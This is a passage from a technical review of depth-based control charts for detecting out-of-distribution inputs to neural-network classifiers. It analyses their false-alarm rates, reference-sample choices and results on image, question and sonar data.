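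where ⌊nα⌋ is nα rounded down. With 100 reference points and α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate is 6/101, or 5.9%, and with 3,000 points it is 5.03%. The limit matters more for small α. An analyst who wants one false alarm in 370 inputs sets α = 0.0027, but with 100 reference points the actual rate is 1/101, or about one in 101. Getting down to 0.0027 takes at least 370 points.

These rates are averages over many possible reference samples, but a deployed chart uses only one. At α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points for samples of 100 points and 0.4 for samples of 3,000.

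None of this shows up in the false-alarm rate within Phase I, because the share of reference points with r ≤ α is ⌊nα⌋/n by construction if there are no ties. In an experiment with 50 reference points per class, Malinovskaya and colleagues report a Phase I rate of 0.04 instead of 0.05 and attribute the difference to rounding. With 50 points, the largest possible share that does not exceed 0.05 is 2 out of 50.

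Another problem is that the usual r chart treats the new point differently from the n reference points. It computes each reference point's depth in a cloud that includes that point, but the cloud doesn't include the new point. With Mahalanobis depth, for example, each reference point pulls the mean towards itself and stretches the covariance in its own direction, so it looks slightly more central than it would if it were a new point.

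The size of this effect depends on how many values the embedding has. For normally distributed embeddings of 16 values and α = 0.05, the standard formulas for T² give a false-alarm rate of more than 20% with 100 reference points, but just over 5% with 3,000. For embeddings of 1,024 values, nearly every new member of the class would set off an alarm even with 3,000 reference points.

If data are plentiful, the analyst can fix this by computing the mean and covariance from one half of the reference sample and ranking new points against the other half. Neither the new points nor the second half then affects the estimates, so the formula above holds exactly, with n as the size of the second half.

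Halfspace depth and simplicial depth with closed simplices need larger samples still, because every new point outside the convex hull gets a rank of 0. Messaoud gives an approximation for the number of corners of the hull of n points from a two-dimensional normal distribution:

2√(2π ln n) − 1.6.

For 100 points this is about 9, so about 9% of new in-control points fall outside the hull. The average run length is then at most about 11 inputs, whatever the value of α. An average of 370 would take around 4,800 reference points, even for embeddings of only two values. Batches make this easier, because a single point outside the hull no longer has to trigger an alarm. With 100 reference points and batches of three, all three points fall outside the hull in less than 0.1% of batches. The reference sample size and the batch size together therefore determine whether a chart based on simplicial depth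 can reach a long in-control run length.

### The Q chart

Liu's Q chart plots the average rank of b consecutive inputs,

Q = (r₁ + … + r_b) / b,

and raises an alarm when the average is too low. It corresponds to Shewhart's chart of batch averages, as the r chart does to the chart of single values.

Its limit comes from the distribution of a sum of uniform variables. If the b ranks are independent and uniform, they are the coordinates of a random point in a cube with sides of length 1. For b = 2 the cube is a square, and the points with r₁ + r₂ ≤ s form a right triangle in its corner with area s²/2, as long as s is at most 1. In b dimensions, the corner has volume s^b/b!, so

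P(r₁ + … + r_b ≤ s) = s^b / b!  for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

Setting this equal to α gives s = (b!·α)^(1/b), and dividing by b turns the sum into an average:

control limit = (b!·α)^(1/b) / b.

For batches of 3 and α = 0.05, b!·α is 0.3, its cube root is 0.669, and the limit is 0.22.

The formula requires s ≤ 1, which means α ≤ 1/b!. For batches of 3, 1/b! is 0.167, so α = 0.05 is allowed. For batches of 5 it is 0.0083, and 0.05 is too large. The reason is geometric. Once s exceeds 1, the corner sticks out of the cube, and s^b/b! counts volume where some rank would have to exceed 1. For s between 1 and 2, there is one such piece for each of the b coordinates, and subtracting them gives

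P(r₁ + … + r₅ ≤ s) = (s⁵ − 5(s − 1)⁵) / 120.

This equation has to be solved for s numerically. For α = 0.05, s = 1.435, which makes the limit 0.287. The simple formula gives 0.286, so breaking its condition makes almost no difference here, but the error grows as α moves further above 1/b!.

For larger batches, the average is approximately normally distributed. A uniform variable has variance 1/12, so the limit is approximately 0.5 − z_α/√(12b), where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Pandolfo and colleagues give this formula for batches of up to 5. For larger batches, they replace 1/b with 1/b + 1/n to account for the finite reference sample. The normal approximation works well at α = 0.05 but less well when α is much smaller. With batches of 5 and α = 0.0027, it gives a limit of 0.141, while the exact value is 0.160. The actual false-alarm rate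 is then about 0.0014, half the intended rate, and the chart detects fewer real changes.

Several moderately low ranks can produce a low average even if none would set off the r chart, but the Q chart can still miss small shifts. Pandolfo and colleagues simulated Q charts with 100 to 500 reference points, batches of 5 to 15 and data of 5 to 25 dimensions. They aimed for an average of 370 batches between false alarms, and the in-control averages were between 347 and 381. After shifts of 0.15 or 0.30 in the location of the data, nearly all the averages were still between 280 and 381 batches. An average wait of about 350 batches, compared with 370 when nothing has changed, is of no practical use, although they call the charts sensitive to small shifts.

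One setting, with Mahalanobis depth, 25 dimensions and 100 reference points, averaged 141 batches. Pandolfo and colleagues attribute this to false alarms from the small sample. Their explanation is plausible given how Mahalanobis depth treats new points, but it is hard to reconcile with their in-control average of 370 for the same setting.

### The S chart

The S chart accumulates deviations from the expected rank:

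S_t = (r₁ − ½) + (r₂ − ½) + … + (r_t − ½).

When the process is in control, the deviations average zero and S wanders around its starting point. After a change that lowers the ranks, S drifts downwards. The S chart is the counterpart of the CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations from a mean.

With an unlimited reference sample, S_t has variance t/12, so the limit after t inputs is −z_α√(t/12). A finite sample of n points adds t²/(12n) to the variance. This term grows with t² because all the ranks share the same reference sample. If that sample makes new points look slightly too outlying, every rank is a little too low, and the error accumulates. When t = n, this shared error contributes as much to the variance as chance variation in the inputs. Pandolfo and colleagues divide S by its standard deviation, which gives a fixed limit of −z_α.

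For example, suppose a class has two-dimensional normal embeddings and their mean moves by one standard deviation. The average rank falls from 0.5 to 0.39, so S drops by about 0.11 per input. The r chart with α = 0.05 signals on about 13% of the shifted inputs, compared with 5% before the shift. Someone reading the chart would need a long record to tell those rates apart by eye. If the shift is present from the start, S reaches its limit after about 19 inputs on average.

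S takes much longer to signal a shift that comes late. After 10,000 in-control inputs the limit is −47.5, and if S is at 0 when the shift begins, it takes about 440 inputs to reach the limit. The limit also gives a false-alarm probability of α only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. Checking S after every input gives more chances of a false alarm, so the run length is no longer 1/α.

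### Foreign inputs near the centre of a class

All three charts rely on unusual inputs having unusual embeddings. If a foreign input lands at (0.2, 0) in the five-point cloud, its Mahalanobis depth is 0.98 and its rank is 0.8, so the r chart accepts it. With a larger reference sample, its rank would be close to 1, meaning that it would look more typical of the class than nearly all of the real examples.

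Such inputs also hide others. If a batch of three has ranks of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.70, the r chart signals on the first at α = 0.05, but the Q chart does not signal because the average is 0.44, twice its lower limit. On the S chart, a foreign input with a rank of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the total, which cancels the contribution of almost four inputs from the shifted class in the example above.

An upper limit could help if many foreign inputs lie near the centre. By symmetry, the upper limit for the average of three ranks would be 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 at the same α. But high ranks can also mean that the inputs have become more typical, which is harmless, and the chart would still miss a single foreign input at the centre. No better depth measure can solve this, because two inputs with the same embedding get the same rank under any depth.

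This problem occurs in practice. When Malinovskaya and colleagues plotted embeddings from their experiments, some of the foreign images and many of the foreign questions lay among the reference points. The plots reduce 16 or 8 dimensions to two, so points that overlap in a plot may be apart in the full space. But the researchers argue convincingly that the overlap is real for the questions, because the foreign questions share the features that the network uses to separate its classes. They suggest that hidden layers closer to the input might still show a difference.

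### Moving averages of ranks

The S chart gives the first input as much weight as the latest, so it reacts slowly to a late change. An exponentially weighted moving average reduces the influence of old inputs by shrinking the weight of each rank by a fixed factor with every new observation. Messaoud developed a chart based on this average for vibrations in a drilling process.

The reference sample in this chart is a window of the m most recent observations, including the newest. The chart computes the depth of each observation within the window and gives the newest one a rank k from 1, the least deep, to m. The rank is then rescaled to run from almost −1 to almost 1:

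e_t = (2/m) · (k − (m + 1)/2).

For a large window this is about 2r − 1. The plotted value is

T_t = min{B, (1 − λ)·T_{t−1} + λ·e_t},

with an alarm when T_t falls below a limit h. The weight λ determines how quickly the chart forgets. The ceiling B stops T from climbing so high during a good spell that a later change takes a long time to bring it down.

Because the window includes the newest point, that point's rank is exactly uniform when the process is in control and there are no ties. For an average of 200 inputs between false alarms, Messaoud sets h to −0.169 for λ = 0.05 and −0.279 for λ = 0.1. If λ = 0.1, T starts at 0 and each new input has r = 0.2 (e = −0.6), then T takes the values −0.06, −0.114, −0.163, −0.206, −0.246 and −0.281, and the sixth input sets off an alarm. None of the six would have set off an alarm on an r chart with α = 0.05.

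In simulations with two-dimensional normal data and Mahalanobis depth, this chart took an average of 24 inputs to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with λ = 0.05 and a window of 1,000. An r chart with the same average of 200 inputs between false alarms would need 42, even with unlimited reference data. The r chart is faster for large shifts. It needs about two inputs to detect a shift of three standard deviations, while the moving average with λ = 0.05 needs at least four to get from 0 to its limit.

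Messaoud also varied the size of the window, with 100,000 simulated runs for each setting. For λ = 0.05, the results were as follows, with shifts in standard deviations:

| Window size | Shortening of the average run length between false alarms | Median inputs to detect a shift of 0.5 | Median inputs to detect a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 110 | 28 |
| 200 | 12% | 82 | 21 |
| 500 | 5% | 66 | 19 |
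| 1,000 | 2% | 62 | 19 |
| 10,000 | – | 59 | 18 |

With 100 observations, early false alarms are no more common than they should be, because the average run is shorter only as a result of the longest runs being shorter. A window of 100 also detects shifts of 1.5 standard deviations or more about as quickly as usual, although a few runs take much longer. For smaller shifts, Messaoud recommends at least 500. A window of only 47 still gave about the right in-control run length, so checking false alarms alone would not have revealed a problem, but the median time to detect a shift of one standard deviation rose to 89 inputs.

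Detection is slow with a moving window because shifted observations enter the reference sample. Once they fill it, the new state looks normal and the ranks are uniform again. A fixed reference sample, such as a set of training embeddings, avoids this. The figure of 500 doesn't apply directly to embeddings, because a fixed sample might need fewer points, while 16-dimensional embeddings need more points than two-dimensional data.

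The choice of depth also affects how quickly the chart detects a shift. In Messaoud's worked example with a window of 10, the chart detected a shift after 5 observations with Mahalanobis depth and about twice as many with simplicial depth. All corners of the convex hull have the same, lowest simplicial depth, so a very outlying new observation ties with the other corners. If there are six corners, it gets the average of ranks 1 to 6, or 3.5, while Mahalanobis depth would give it rank 1.

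Pandolfo and colleagues report that Liu and co-workers later built a moving-average chart on simplicial depth to improve on the earlier charts. Cascos and López-Díaz explain that this chart ranks the mean of several consecutive observations, and they extend the idea to other summaries, such as the mean and standard deviation together. They draw many random batches from the historical data, compute the summary and its depth for each, and use the α-quantile of those depths as the limit for new batches.

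Averaging the vectors preserves the direction of a shift, which ranks discard. Two points on opposite sides of a class can have the same low rank, but their mean lies near the centre. Suppose again that the embeddings are two-dimensional and normal with an ample reference sample, and take batches of 5 with α = 0.05:

| Change | Batches detected by averaging the ranks | Batches detected by averaging the vectors |
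|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by one standard deviation | 22% | 50% |
| Variance doubles in every direction | 38% | 22% |

So the better choice depends on the expected change. A new camera might push all the embeddings of a class in the same direction, which favours averaging the vectors. The embeddings of many kinds of foreign input would scatter in different directions, which favours averaging the ranks. Averaging the vectors also requires a separate batch for each class, whereas ranks from different classes can share a batch.

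### Charts and tests from 2025 and 2026

*Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (Nascimento, Batista and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of the gaps in these charts, though not specifically for neural networks. It proposes a chart for several variables that plots an estimated probability density instead of a depth. The method fits a distribution to each variable separately, then joins the fits with a copula, a function that describes how the variables depend on one another. The control limit is the α-quantile of the density among points simulated from the fitted model, and a new observation with a lower density sets off an alarm.

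This chart doesn't assume normality, but it is still parametric, because the analyst has to choose families of distributions and copulas that fit the data. In principle, density works better than depth for a class with two clumps, because density can be low in the gap between them, where depth may be high. But a model with a single peak for each variable would smooth over the gap. Nascimento and colleagues tested the chart in simulations with up to 20 variables, which would cover an embedding of 16 values but not one of 1,024.

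*Asymptotic linear dependence and ellipse statistics for multivariate two-sample homogeneity test* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also uses depth, and compares two whole samples. If both come from the same distribution and are large, the test statistic approximately follows the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom, so the limit at α = 0.05 is 3.84. This is a single test rather than a chart, but a monitor could apply it to successive batches, much like the Q chart. The approximation needs batches larger than three or five, though.

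Most nonparametric charts of the last two decades deal with Phase II, although their success depends on a sound Phase I. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) presents charts that use runs and patterns in the historical observations, which can reveal that a process was already unstable when the reference data were collected. Training sets often have no meaningful time order, so this check would suit a classifier better if its reference sample came from a logged stream of inputs.

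## What the charts did on images, questions and sonar signals

Malinovskaya and colleagues tested the r chart on three real classification tasks, whose inputs were photographs, written questions and sonar echoes. For each task they trained one network and built a reference sample for every class. They ran the chart on ordinary test data and on inputs that belonged to none of the classes. The control limit was α = 0.05, as in the simulated test.

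The networks were small even by the standards of January 2024, when Malinovskaya and colleagues published these results. The networks' embeddings had 16, 8 and 3 values, compared with 1,024 for SwinV2-B.

Almost every chart had a false-alarm rate of 5% on the reference data. The limit is set so that the lowest-ranked 5% of the reference points fall at or below it, so this would happen even if random numbers replaced the depths. The rate can reveal ties, as it did for simplicial depth, but evidence that a chart works has to come from inputs outside the reference sample.

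### Images

The image task uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Malinovskaya and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 50,000 of them, using a design called deep layer aggregation, which combines features from several stages of the network. After 88 passes through the training data, the network classified 90.43% of the other 10,000 images correctly. This is a modest result for CIFAR-10. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting foreign inputs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached 95.06% with ResNet-18, a common image network that made about half as many errors.

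Each class has 5,000 training images. The reference sample for a class was the 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 correctly classified images with the highest softmax scores.

Malinovskaya and colleagues drew the 400 foreign images from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with 100 classes, taking 100 images each of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets. Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 among the harder foreign data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because both collections come from the same larger one and their images differ in subject but hardly in style. A chart therefore can't succeed just by detecting a different picture format. But the four chosen classes are distinctive, and foxes, which look much more like dogs, would probably have been harder.

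In this table, the first figure in each pair is the signal rate on ordinary images and the second is the correct detection rate on foreign ones:

| Depth | 2,000 reference points | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 51% / 92% | 43% / 88% | 34% / 79% |
| Robust halfspace | 54% / 93% | 46% / 90% | 37% / 83% |
| Asymmetric projection, coordinate descent | 49% / 92% | 40% / 86% | 32% / 78% |
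| Asymmetric projection, Nelder–Mead | 49% / 92% | 41% / 87% | 31% / 79% |
| Asymmetric projection, refined random search | 50% / 92% | 41% / 86% | 31% / 78% |
| Symmetric projection, coordinate descent | 48% / 91% | 41% / 87% | 33% / 78% |
| Symmetric projection, Nelder–Mead | 47% / 91% | 39% / 86% | 31% / 78% |
| Symmetric projection, refined random search | 48% / 89% | 39% / 84% | 30% / 73% |

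The charts detected most of the foreign images, but they also raised alarms on at least 30% of ordinary ones, when the intended rate was 5%. Misclassified images accounted for only about a quarter of the alarms at 4,000 reference points. Larger reference samples reduced the alarms on ordinary images but made the charts miss more foreign ones.

With asymmetric projection depth, the Nelder–Mead search and 4,000 reference points, the chart raises an alarm every 3.2 ordinary images on average. If all images suddenly become foreign, it raises one after an average of 1.3 images. Someone who watches the rate of alarms can use that difference, but a single alarm is weak evidence that an image is foreign. If 100 of 10,000 images are foreign, about 79 of them set off an alarm, but so do about 3,070 of the ordinary images, so only 2.5% of the alarms come from foreign images.

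The choice of depth made little difference. With 4,000 reference points, the detection rate exceeded the signal rate by 43 to 48 percentage points for every depth. Charts using robust halfspace depth detected the most foreign images but also raised the most alarms on ordinary ones, as a higher α would do with any depth. The paper doesn't compare detection rates with α adjusted for each depth so that the signal rates match, which would be fairer.

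Mahalanobis depth detected 79% of the foreign images, the same share as asymmetric projection depth with Nelder–Mead. Its signal rate on ordinary images was 34%, compared with 31% for projection depth. That is about 300 extra alarms on 10,000 images, too many to be chance. But Mahalanobis depth took a tiny fraction of the computing time.

### Questions

The second task uses factual questions from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), sorted into six categories. Malinovskaya and colleagues trained a network on 700 questions from each of four of them: numeric values (such as "What is the size of Argentina?"), descriptions and abstract concepts, entities, and human beings.

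The network turns each word into a vector. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer processes the vectors in order, keeps a running summary of the sentence, and feeds it to a layer of eight neurons. The chart monitors the values of these eight neurons, which form the embedding. After 25 passes through the training data, the network classified 81.17% of 600 test questions correctly. The 60 foreign questions came from the two remaining categories, abbreviations and locations.

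The results were poor. The figures are again the signal rate on ordinary questions and the detection rate on foreign ones, with both projection depths computed by Nelder–Mead:

| Depth | 400 reference points | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 68% / 58% | 45% / 45% | 35% / 30% |
| Robust halfspace | 69% / 67% | 60% / 58% | 37% / 42% |
| Asymmetric projection | 62% / 50% | 43% / 37% | 34% / 30% |
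| Symmetric projection | 65% / 53% | 45% / 38% | 32% / 30% |

The chart signalled more often on ordinary questions than on foreign ones in 22 of the 24 combinations of depth and sample size, counting those with the other two search algorithms. One combination was a tie. Only robust halfspace depth with 600 reference points signalled more often on foreign questions, by five percentage points.

A chart that raised alarms at random would have the same alarm rate on both kinds of question. With only 60 foreign questions, even the gap between 62% and 50% could be due to chance, so the charts were not necessarily worse than random. But there is no sign that they distinguished the two kinds of question.

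Malinovskaya and colleagues attribute this to the features that both kinds of question share, which make their embeddings overlap. Their example of an entity question is "What is the tallest piece on a chessboard?" A location question such as "What is the tallest mountain in Peru?" has almost the same wording, and nothing in the training required the network to separate the two. The softmax scores fit this explanation. The 60 foreign questions had high scores, much like those of the 487 correctly classified test questions, while the scores of the 113 misclassified test questions were spread far more widely.

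Overlap with the reference samples can't fully explain this result, though. If the foreign questions looked just like the reference questions, only about 5% of them would set off an alarm, but 50% did. They behaved like the new ordinary questions, and many questions of both kinds lay outside the reference samples. In the plots by Malinovskaya and colleagues, the reference samples miss most of the regions that contain ordinary test questions. So the network failed to separate foreign questions from ordinary ones, and the reference samples also failed to represent the ordinary ones.

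### Sonar signals

The sonar data consist of 208 echoes, 111 from metal cylinders and 97 from rocks. Sixty numbers between 0 and 1 describe each echo's spectrum. The network has layers of 60, 30, 15, 3 and 1 neurons, and the output of the three-neuron layer is the embedding. Malinovskaya and colleagues trained the network on 85 echoes of each class for 39 epochs, and it classified 31 of the remaining 38 echoes correctly. The reference samples contained 50, 60 or 70 echoes per class.

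The 30 foreign signals were artificial. Malinovskaya and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a two-parameter distribution over values between 0 and 1, to the pooled numbers from each class. They then divided each parameter for cylinders by the matching one for rocks and drew the foreign signals from a third beta distribution with the two ratios as its parameters.

This probably made the foreign signals very easy to detect. If the two classes have similar parameters, both ratios are close to 1, and a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1 is uniform. The foreign signals would then be nearly pure noise, with no relation between neighbouring values, whereas the spectrum of a real echo normally has some structure.

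Every depth measure except simplicial depth detected all 30 foreign signals at every reference sample size. Simplicial depth detected none, for the same reason as in the simulated test.

The other depths differed only in their alarms on the 38 ordinary echoes:

| Depth | 50 reference points | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 26% | 16% | 5% |
| Robust halfspace | 61% | 50% | 37% |
| Asymmetric projection, Nelder–Mead | 16% | 24% | 5% |
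| Symmetric projection, Nelder–Mead | 5% | 0% | 11% |

The sample has 38 echoes, so 5% means two alarms and 11% means four. A chart with a true alarm rate of 5% would raise four or fewer alarms on a sample this size about 96% of the time, so the differences between 0%, 5% and 11% don't show which depth is better. Robust halfspace depth raised at least 14 alarms, which is clearly too many.

### Batches of three and five

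Malinovskaya and colleagues also tried the Q chart, which averages the ranks of a batch, with 3,000 reference images or 400 reference questions per class. Averaging increased both kinds of alarm:

| Task | Batch size | Alarms on ordinary batches | Alarms on foreign batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 3 | 54–59% | 96–98% |
| Images | 5 | 71–76% | 100% |
| Questions | 3 | 71–75% | 57–72% |
| Questions | 5 | 74–77% | 70–90% |

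The ranges cover the different depths. The last figure looks encouraging, but 60 foreign questions make at most 12 batches of five.

The charts probably raise many alarms on ordinary batches because new ordinary inputs have lower ranks than they should. Averaging reduces the random variation but not this shift, so the chart detects it more reliably, just as it would detect a real change. Malinovskaya and colleagues attribute the alarms to the change in control limits, but those limits already allow for the averaging and would give a false alarm rate of about 5% if the ranks were independent and uniform.

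The Q chart's false-alarm rate on the reference data depends partly on which points share a batch, so it is not fixed by the chart's design. The rate was 7–13% for images and 11–20% for questions. Since the individual ranks are spread evenly, low ranks must have tended to fall in the same batches. This may have happened because the reference points were still sorted by softmax score, which would put the less typical ones next to each other.

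### Sampling error and retraining

If a chart detects a share p of n independent inputs, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is 2.0 percentage points for the 79% detection rate on 400 images and 6.5 for the 50% rate on 60 questions. For the sonar signals, where the charts detected 30 out of 30, the formula gives zero, which would mean the true rate is certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses this failure in small tests of language models and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson intervals for the three detection rates are 75–83% for images, 38–62% for questions and 89–100% for sonar signals.

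The interval for images is probably too narrow, because the 400 images come from only four classes. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem with exam questions that share a reading passage. Malinovskaya and colleagues don't report the detection rate for each class. If it were 95% for rockets, 90% for trains, 75% for butterflies and 56% for kangaroos, the average would still be 79%, but its standard error as an estimate for foreign classes in general would be about 9 points instead of 2.

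None of these calculations covers the variation from one trained network to another. Training starts from random weights, so retraining gives a network with different embeddings, even if the accuracy is nearly the same. Malinovskaya and colleagues trained one network per task. They repeated the image experiment with ten randomly chosen reference samples, and the rates varied very little, but they used the same network each time.

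Other work on CIFAR-10 suggests that retraining a network can change how well a detector works. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 three times and measured how well a detector based on Mahalanobis distance separated ordinary images from similar foreign ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a random foreign image gets a more unusual score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. AUROC averaged 84.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, while the classifier's accuracy varied by only 0.3 points. Differences of two or three points between depths could therefore disappear or reverse after retraining.

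The training method also affects how well a detector works. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that a training term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster improved a network's accuracy but lowered the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-distance detector from 94.8% to 93.7%. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for about 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone. None of the 21 detectors was a depth chart, but many also use late-layer embeddings, so a ranking of depths from one network may not hold for another.

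In the image experiment, a depth chart detected most foreign images of four kinds, but in the question experiment it did no better than chance at detecting foreign inputs. These results show that both outcomes are possible. Because each task used only one network, they don't show how often a chart would succeed on other networks.

### The recommended depth

The results on real data give little support for recommending asymmetric projection depth with the Nelder–Mead search. For images, Malinovskaya and colleagues themselves preferred symmetric projection depth with 2,000 or 3,000 reference points, and the asymmetric version only with 4,000. For questions, they marked robust halfspace depth with 400 reference points as the best compromise, although it signalled on 69% of ordinary questions. For sonar, they favoured symmetric projection depth with 50 reference points or Mahalanobis depth with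 70.

The recommendation is based mainly on the simulated test and on the argument that a depth measure should follow the shape of a skewed cloud of points. The argument is sound, but Mahalanobis depth also found every foreign point in the simulated test.

On a web page about the paper, Malinovskaya and colleagues write that asymmetric projection depth reliably flagged changes "while keeping false alarms low". That was true in the simulation and in some of the sonar settings, but not for images, where the signal rate was at least 31%, or for questions, where it was at least 33%.

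Mahalanobis depth is a sensible first choice for embeddings of this size because it did about as well and takes almost no computing time. If a class's embeddings are strongly skewed, an analyst can compare Mahalanobis depth with asymmetric projection depth on ordinary inputs that are in neither the training set nor the reference sample.

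## The reference sample and the false alarms on normal inputs

With the recommended depth and 4,000 reference points, the image chart signalled on 31% of ordinary images instead of the intended 5%. At that rate, if 1% of incoming images were foreign, only about one alarm in 40 would be for a foreign image.

That last figure depends on three quantities: the share π of inputs that are foreign, the share d of foreign inputs that set off an alarm, and the share s of ordinary inputs that do. The proportion of alarms that come from foreign inputs is

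πd / (πd + (1 − π)s).

For the image chart, π = 0.01, d = 0.79 and s = 0.31. If s had been the intended 5% and the chart had still detected 79% of the foreign images, the proportion of alarms that were right would be 0.14, or one in seven. For half of the alarms to be right, s would have to be below 0.8%. So when foreign inputs are rare, most alarms are false even on a chart that works as intended. But this chart signalled on normal inputs six times as often as intended, because of the reference sample, the classifier's own mistakes, and the difference between training images and new ones.

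### Choosing reference images by softmax score

Each reference sample consisted of the training images with the highest softmax scores. These images tend to be typical members of their class, so the sample leaves out much of the ordinary variation, and a new image that is only slightly unusual looks like an outlier.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the network classifies all 5,000 training images of a class correctly and softmax scores rank them in the same order as depth. A reference sample of the 4,000 highest-scoring images then leaves out the outermost 1,000. The control limit cuts off another 5% of the 4,000, or 200, so 1,200 of the 5,000 training images (24%) would set off an alarm. The share would be 43% with 3,000 reference images and 62% with 2,000.

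In an appendix, Malinovskaya and colleagues drew the reference samples at random from the correctly classified training images instead. To save computing time, they tried only the symmetric version of projection depth. These are the results with the Nelder–Mead search, next to those for the highest-scoring images:

| Reference images per class | Alarms on ordinary images | Alarms on foreign images | Share of alarms from foreign images, if 1% are foreign |
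|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 at random | 18% | 59–60% | 3.2–3.3% |
| 4,000 with the highest scores | 31% | 78% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 with the highest scores | 39% | 86% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 with the highest scores | 47% | 91% | 1.9% |

When the reference sample was drawn at random, its size made almost no difference. Larger samples appeared to help in the main experiment only because the images were selected, and a sample that includes more of a class's 5,000 images can't be as selective.

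The four rows lie on a single curve when the alarm rate on foreign images is plotted against the rate on ordinary images. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Moving from a random sample to the 4,000 highest-scoring images adds 13 percentage points of alarms on ordinary images and 18 or 19 on foreign ones. Moving from the top 3,000 to the top 2,000 adds 8 points on ordinary images but only 5 on foreign ones. Random samples with Mahalanobis depth (21% on ordinary images, 62% on foreign ones) and robust halfspace depth (23% and about 64%) fall within about two points of the same curve.

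So selecting by softmax score has much the same effect as raising α. Malinovskaya and colleagues recommend this selection method to users who want more sensitive detection and can accept more alarms on ordinary inputs. A random sample with a higher α would probably give a similar result, and the analyst could also see from the limit how strict the chart was meant to be. They did not run the random samples at other values of α, so the similarity is untested.

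### Misclassified images

With random selection, 18% of ordinary images still set off an alarm. Some of these alarms come from the 958 test images that the network misclassified. On average over the depths and sample sizes in the main experiment, 92% of the misclassified images set off an alarm, compared with 25–49% of the correctly classified images.

Whether an alarm on a misclassified image is false depends on what the chart is for. The alarm correctly rejects the null hypothesis that Malinovskaya and colleagues test, which is that the image comes from the distribution of its predicted class. It is also useful to someone who wants to know which predictions to trust. With symmetric projection depth and 4,000 reference images, the chart signalled on 83% of the misclassified images and 25% of the correctly classified ones. The network's accuracy was therefore about 97.7% on the images without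 an alarm, compared with 90.4% on the whole test set.

The same alarms are false for someone who wants to know whether the data have changed, because the inputs are no different and the network made mistakes at this rate before deployment too. An operator can allow for a steady rate of such alarms only if they know what it is. It is clearer to report the two rates separately, as Malinovskaya and colleagues do.

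Misclassification can't account for the whole excess. In the example above, the chart signalled on 25% of the correctly classified images. The appendix doesn't give this rate for random reference samples, but the totals limit what it could be. If all 958 misclassified images set off an alarm, they would make up 9.6 of the 18 percentage points, and the remaining 8.4 points would mean alarms on about 9% of the correctly classified images. If fewer misclassified images set off an alarm, the rate on the correctly classified ones was higher, up to 18%.

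The questions show the same pattern. With 600 reference questions per class, the charts signalled on 61–72% of the misclassified questions, depending on the depth, and on 25–29% of the correctly classified ones.

### Why new embeddings look more unusual than training embeddings

The reference embeddings come from images the network was trained on. Training adjusts the weights to make those images easy to classify, which tends to pull their embeddings towards the middle of their class. The weights were not adjusted for new images of the same kind, so the embeddings of those images scatter more widely.

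The extreme form of this is called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that if training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the last-layer embeddings of each class converge towards a single point. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether the same happens with new data. They divided the average squared distance of an embedding from its class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean, so a ratio near zero means collapse.

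They trained several image networks on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero, which took about 200 passes through the data for CIFAR-10. On the training images, this ratio often fell almost to zero. On the test images, it stayed well above the training value for every combination of network and dataset. This held even under a weaker definition, which only requires each test embedding to be near one of the collapse points, even if that point belongs to the wrong class.

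A chart needs far less than full collapse to go wrong. Suppose that the embeddings of a class are normally distributed in 16 dimensions and that new embeddings have the same centre and shape as the training embeddings but a slightly larger standard deviation in every direction. A Mahalanobis limit that 5% of the training embeddings exceed then gives these alarm rates:

| Extra spread of new embeddings | Alarms on new embeddings |
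|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 31% |

The alarm rates climb quickly because the extra spread adds up over all 16 dimensions. For normal embeddings, an extra spread of 5–12% would produce alarm rates of 9–18%, which is the possible range for correctly classified images with random reference samples.

The size of the difference varies a good deal in practice. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on two image tasks and two text tasks and found that neural collapse did not occur within the usual training time. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) found nearly complete collapse on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but argues that large modern datasets prevent it. Full collapse takes long training, but according to *MahaVar*,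 the trend towards it appears earlier in many kinds of network.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse on new data. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, notes that this depends on the dataset and calls for better thresholds. In *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove that training a three-layer network on well-separated classes can reach both collapse and near-zero test loss. An image classifier that gets one test image in ten wrong does not closely match that case.

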